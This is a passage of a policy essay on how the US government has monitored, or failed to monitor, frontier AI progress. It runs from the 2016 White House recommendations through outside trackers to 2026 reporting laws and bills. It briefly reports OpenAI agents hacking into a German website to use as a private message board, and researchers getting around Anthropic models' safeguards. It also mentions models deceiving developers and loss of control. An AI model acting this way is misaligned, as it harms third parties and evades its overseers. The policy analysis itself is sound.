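The 2016 report, Garris's slides, the 2018 charter and the November 2018 update do not contain a list of milestones. The White House's *Key Strategic Documents* has no obvious candidate either. Its 26 entries cover AI policy from June 2017 to January 2021 and include executive orders, guidance on self-driving cars and military strategies. The most promising title is the *2016–2019 Progress Report*, but NITRD's page for it describes an account of progress that federal agencies had made. The Subcommittee still existed late in Trump's first term, when the White House listed it under the Committee on Technology. That committee's concerns at the time included "managing Federal AI research".

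Officials may still have written reports for internal use. Recommendation 10 only required the Subcommittee to consider telling the public, so it could have briefed senior officials every month without publishing anything. The Select Committee also worked partly in private. The public could not attend its first meeting, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, complained about this in *White House Organizes Secret Meeting on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). EPIC (2018) later had to use a freedom of information request to get emails about the committee between OSTP and the National Science Foundation.

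The lack of a published list is therefore weak evidence that officials never wrote one. The charters are stronger evidence against sustained monitoring, because they set out these bodies' purposes. If the work continued after 2018, it was not included in the Select Committee's functions or in the published description of the Subcommittee's functions.

### Trackers outside government

People outside government began to publish this kind of information in 2017. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, started a project to measure AI progress because there was no single good source for the best results across the field. EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start addressing on "legal, political, and technical safety fronts", and argued that policymakers needed to anticipate problems instead of catching up with them. The 2016 report had made much the same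 case for early warning, but EFF did not mention the report when it launched the project.

Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, gathered results from research papers, review articles, blogs and existing collections, including one by Jack Clark and Miles Brundage. They put the results in an online notebook that anyone could add to. It covered games, vision, speech, translation, reading and science exams, with sections on safety, fairness and privacy. For each problem, they listed one or more tests and the scores that particular systems had achieved on them. For example, they listed a system from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that scored 61.3 on elementary-school science questions without diagrams, but only 34.3 on middle-school questions with diagrams.

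The notebook came closer to a list of milestones than anything the government published. Eckersley and Nasser could tag a problem as solvable by the most capable people, solvable only by the very best people or organisations, or not yet solvable by anyone. They also proposed testing generality by whether a single system could solve every other problem marked as solved in the notebook. This test is demanding and fairly easy to check, and it gets harder as the field advances. They had more trouble with transfer learning. They suggested training a program on one arcade shooting game and seeing how well it played another, but they left such tests as placeholders, noting that they needed to be specified more clearly.

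EFF has not updated the notebook since 2017, so the record stops just before the transfer-learning milestone in language was probably reached. The project had funding from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, but it relied on volunteers for new results, and nobody was responsible for maintaining it.

Stanford's AI Index has lasted much longer, reaching its eighth edition by 2025. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) measured the volume of activity, such as conference attendance and investment in start-ups, separately from technical performance, such as how well computers understood images or proved theorems. It also included expert comments and a short list of areas where AI was approaching or passing human performance. Stanford HAI names policymakers among the Index's intended readers, but its account of the first edition does not credit the White House with the idea.

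These collections would have saved the Subcommittee a lot of work, but someone would still have had to judge which policies needed to change and whether a jump in a reading-test score made General AI more likely within ten years, then present those judgements to people who could act on them. At least one federal committee, the Select Committee, did consult the AI Index. Its 2019 plan cited the 2018 edition in a footnote to a passage on why general-purpose AI would need sustained research.

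## Later proposals for government monitoring of AI

In 2016 most basic AI research came from universities and commercial laboratories that regularly published their results. The National Science and Technology Council warned that if competition made companies more secretive, monitoring would become harder and the public might grow more worried. It offered no remedy, and later proposals differ mainly in how they deal with such secrecy.

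By late 2026 the warning had largely come true. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. An official who tested every AI product on the market would be measuring past progress, without knowing how far behind the measurements were. Many employees at the two companies no longer believe that their employers can safely release their strongest models. A company may therefore withhold a model because it is dangerous, as well as for competitive reasons, and governments have the most reason to know about the dangerous models.

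Companies can be secretive about accidents too. In May 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into a German website and used it as a message board for one another. The public found out in September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps".

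### Measuring what any customer can buy

Five years after the White House report, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) set out what a monitoring programme would involve. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, whose collection of AI results EFF had drawn on in 2017, had moved to Anthropic. They thought AI kept surprising governments because officials relied on slow, occasional meetings with experts. OSTP had held workshops of this kind in 2016.

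"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" (2021) defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to track changes. Its main example is facial recognition. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems and found that they performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems the following year and also found large disparities. Both were one-time measurements, and a government that kept running such tests could monitor whether the systems were getting fairer.

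Whittlestone and Clark propose that governments monitor AI systems already in use for bias, unreliability and other harms, and track how quickly each industry adopts AI. To monitor new capabilities, governments would follow research papers and benchmark scores, and judge how mature the technology is in areas that matter to policy. One of their sample questions is what applications might be possible in two to five years, which is a much easier forecast to check than one about General AI decades away.

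They advised governments to start with small pilot projects, such as a national record of harms caused by AI, a survey of whom the main datasets represent, or a count of who controls the talent, data and computing that AI needs. They also suggested a competition to measure what industrial robots can do, which would have provided the fixed test and the judge that the housecleaning milestone lacked.

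Recommendation 12 had relied on companies to share what they knew. In their biggest departure from it, Whittlestone and Clark wrote in a footnote that they did not want governments to seek privileged access to company information, and would limit monitoring to what an ordinary customer could learn. That way, no company can stop the work by refusing to cooperate, and officials can publish the results without revealing trade secrets. The limit also suits AI companies, one of which employed Clark. But this approach works only while the products on sale are close to the best that exist, and by late 2026 they were not.

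The paper also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would increasingly know things that governments did not, AI products would catch policymakers by surprise, and the result would be "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

### Compulsory reporting, and its repeal

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, made companies report to the federal government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The duty applied to any company developing a model that would take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The company had to report three things:

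- its training plans, current and future
- how it protected the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and all that a thief needs to copy it
- the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model do harm

Owners of the largest computing clusters also had to report where they were and how powerful.

The part about future training was the most valuable for early warning, since officials learned about a model before it existed. Companies did not have to report when they expected to reach any milestone, and the order gave officials no power to stop a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended compulsory reporting after less than fifteen months and was the second time a change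 of president had disrupted federal monitoring.

The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, a testing body set up by Biden's Commerce Department, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. According to Controlplane Labs' *They Asked for Regulation*, its mission narrowed to cybersecurity, biosecurity and the evaluation of foreign AI systems. The last of these is close to the monitoring proposed in Recommendation 11. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that the Chinese models were behind in performance and security. CAISI could run these tests because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. It would not have this access if a foreign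 laboratory kept its best models private.

CAISI's position is also insecure. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out that CAISI exists only because a commerce secretary created it. Another secretary could presumably close it.

### Voluntary in name

According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up an officially voluntary scheme that lets companies have federal agencies assess new models for national security risks, and it ruled out compulsory licences. That month the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found a way around the models' safeguards. Mills describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights.

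*Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but drew a very different response. The administration later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic without explaining why or what had made the model safe. Nobody had decided beforehand how to respond to a failed safeguard, so the outcome depended on the officials in charge that month. The enforcement was hurried, as Whittlestone and Clark had predicted lawmaking would be.

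Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that in October the White House added a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The 2016 recommendations had not included anyone like Clayton, who had access to intelligence on foreign laboratories and direct access to the president. By December the Force had given frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, treat federal approval before release as the administration's current practice, regardless of what the June order called it.

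California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring transparency and incident reporting by frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains. The European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but what they must report depends on how the law defines an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a software library service, and suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain why.

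### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have tried several times to put federal reporting or testing into law. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A House bill of June 2026 would have made developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). By December, three larger bills had superseded them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

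| | 2016 recommendations | Executive Order 14110 | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches | A committee of agency officials | Commerce Department | Commerce Department and licensed private verifiers | Commerce Department and private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| What they measure | General progress and milestones | Training plans, security, test results | Catastrophic risks and safety incidents | Whether a model is fit for release | Whether a model meets federal safety standards |
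| Must companies report? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Senior officials, perhaps the public | Federal government | The public sees safety plans; officials see verifiers' reports | The regulator | The regulator |
| What a warning sets off | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Emergency order to suspend or restrict a model | Refusal of approval | Block on release, or emergency halt |

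Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would require each large developer to publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The public would get something close to the list of milestones that the Subcommittee never published, although each company would write its own. Developers would also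 have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, which would address part of the secrecy problem.

But a company counts as "large" only if, over three years, it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that sold nothing would fall outside the definition no matter how much it spent. It would therefore have fewer duties than a company with customers, even though it would be harder to monitor from outside.

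On 3 December, Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act. The act would set up full licensing, under which no advanced model could be released until the regulator approved it.

The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest of these proposals, was still a discussion draft in early December. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, had published an outline on 19 November that promises incident reporting and civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally, so unreleased models would also face scrutiny. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, it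 would need a trusted measure of capability, which would again raise the difficulties of choosing benchmarks.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The whole rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores took less than half that time. None of the three bills had become law by early December, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

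These bills would mostly have the government monitor dangers, while the 2016 recommendations covered AI progress in general. A model could pass an important milestone toward General AI without causing an incident or failing a safety test. A smaller proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is closer to the 2016 idea because it would direct CAISI to follow trends in how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. If the 2016 report's scenario of AI that designs better AI is right, this is probably the most useful single trend to watch.

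### When companies warned the government first

By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had done roughly what Recommendation 12 called for. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the US government before announcing the findings on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

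By then the government had acted. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that this followed disclosures from the two companies. The US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Officials could recommend a specific step because the newer standards already existed, but they have no equivalent step to recommend for the arrival of General AI.

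The case is weaker evidence for relying on companies' goodwill. The companies decided what to disclose and when, and they reported a result they already had, whereas Recommendation 12 also covered future milestones. A less cooperative company with the same discovery might have said nothing. Its silence might not have broken the FRONTIER Act either, at least under the July text's duty to report critical safety incidents. That duty covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, but not the discovery of a flaw in encryption.

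### Watching for the point of no return

The 2016 report's case for waiting to act on superintelligence depended on seeing it approach. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) doubts that governments would see it in time. MIRI, where Barnett works, took experts' uncertainty in 2016 as a reason to avoid broad regulation. Barnett argues that uncertainty is instead a reason for governments to act early, so that they keep the option of restraining AI later.

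Barnett envisions a ban on training models with more than a set amount of computing. To enforce it, governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new ones, and let rival states check compliance. The paper lists fifteen ways governments could lose this option and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, including the development of a catastrophically dangerous model.

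A model may need 10,000 or more chips to train, but a few can run it afterwards, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. By this reasoning, a warning from a test of a finished model would come too late, even if the test took place before the developer used the model. Executive Order 14110's reports on planned training and the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would have been more useful.

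Governments could track AI capabilities to judge when restraint is necessary, but Barnett accepts that benchmarks miss some important abilities and that it may be impossible to know when the point of no return is near. The case for acting early therefore depends heavily on its cost. Barnett considers the cost of keeping the option of restraint open relatively small, which is plausible for tracking chips. Stopping the training of new models would cost far more, and a government would still need some evidence to decide when to do that.

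The paper also shows why a fixed computing threshold weakens over time. It cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. The FRONTIER Act uses the 2023 order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even at the slowest estimated rate, a developer in July 2026 would have needed only about a twentieth of that computing to match what it achieved in October 2023, and so would have stayed well under the threshold. The July text would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it.

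### Can outsiders know enough?

In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (American Enterprise Institute), Howell (2024) raises a problem for all these schemes. Regulated companies always know far more about what they are doing than the officials who oversee them. With AI, Howell adds, even the developers are still learning what their systems can do. Rules that require companies to document their risks depend on somebody already knowing what those risks are.

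Compulsory disclosure partly addresses the first difficulty. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require companies to report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, and sooner if something important changed. The government would publish a combined report each year. This is meant to keep officials from missing advances inside companies, a gap that Whittlestone and Clark's customer-level access would leave. Evaluators working inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, could also see things that nobody had thought to report.

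Howell's second point partly weakens the first. If developers don't fully understand their own systems, a competent outsider may find things they have missed. Gender Shades did this with commercial products, and IBM updated its facial recognition in response. To do the same for frontier models, outside testers need enough access and skill, but they don't need to know everything the developer knows.

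Skill may be the harder of the two to get. Howell notes that AI companies and regulators compete for the same scarce people, and thinks regulators also need experience of how the industry works. Trahan's office argued in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that private verifiers would be more agile than a federal regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts only about five frontier laboratories and suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent. But it warns that compulsory testing by CAISI would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model.
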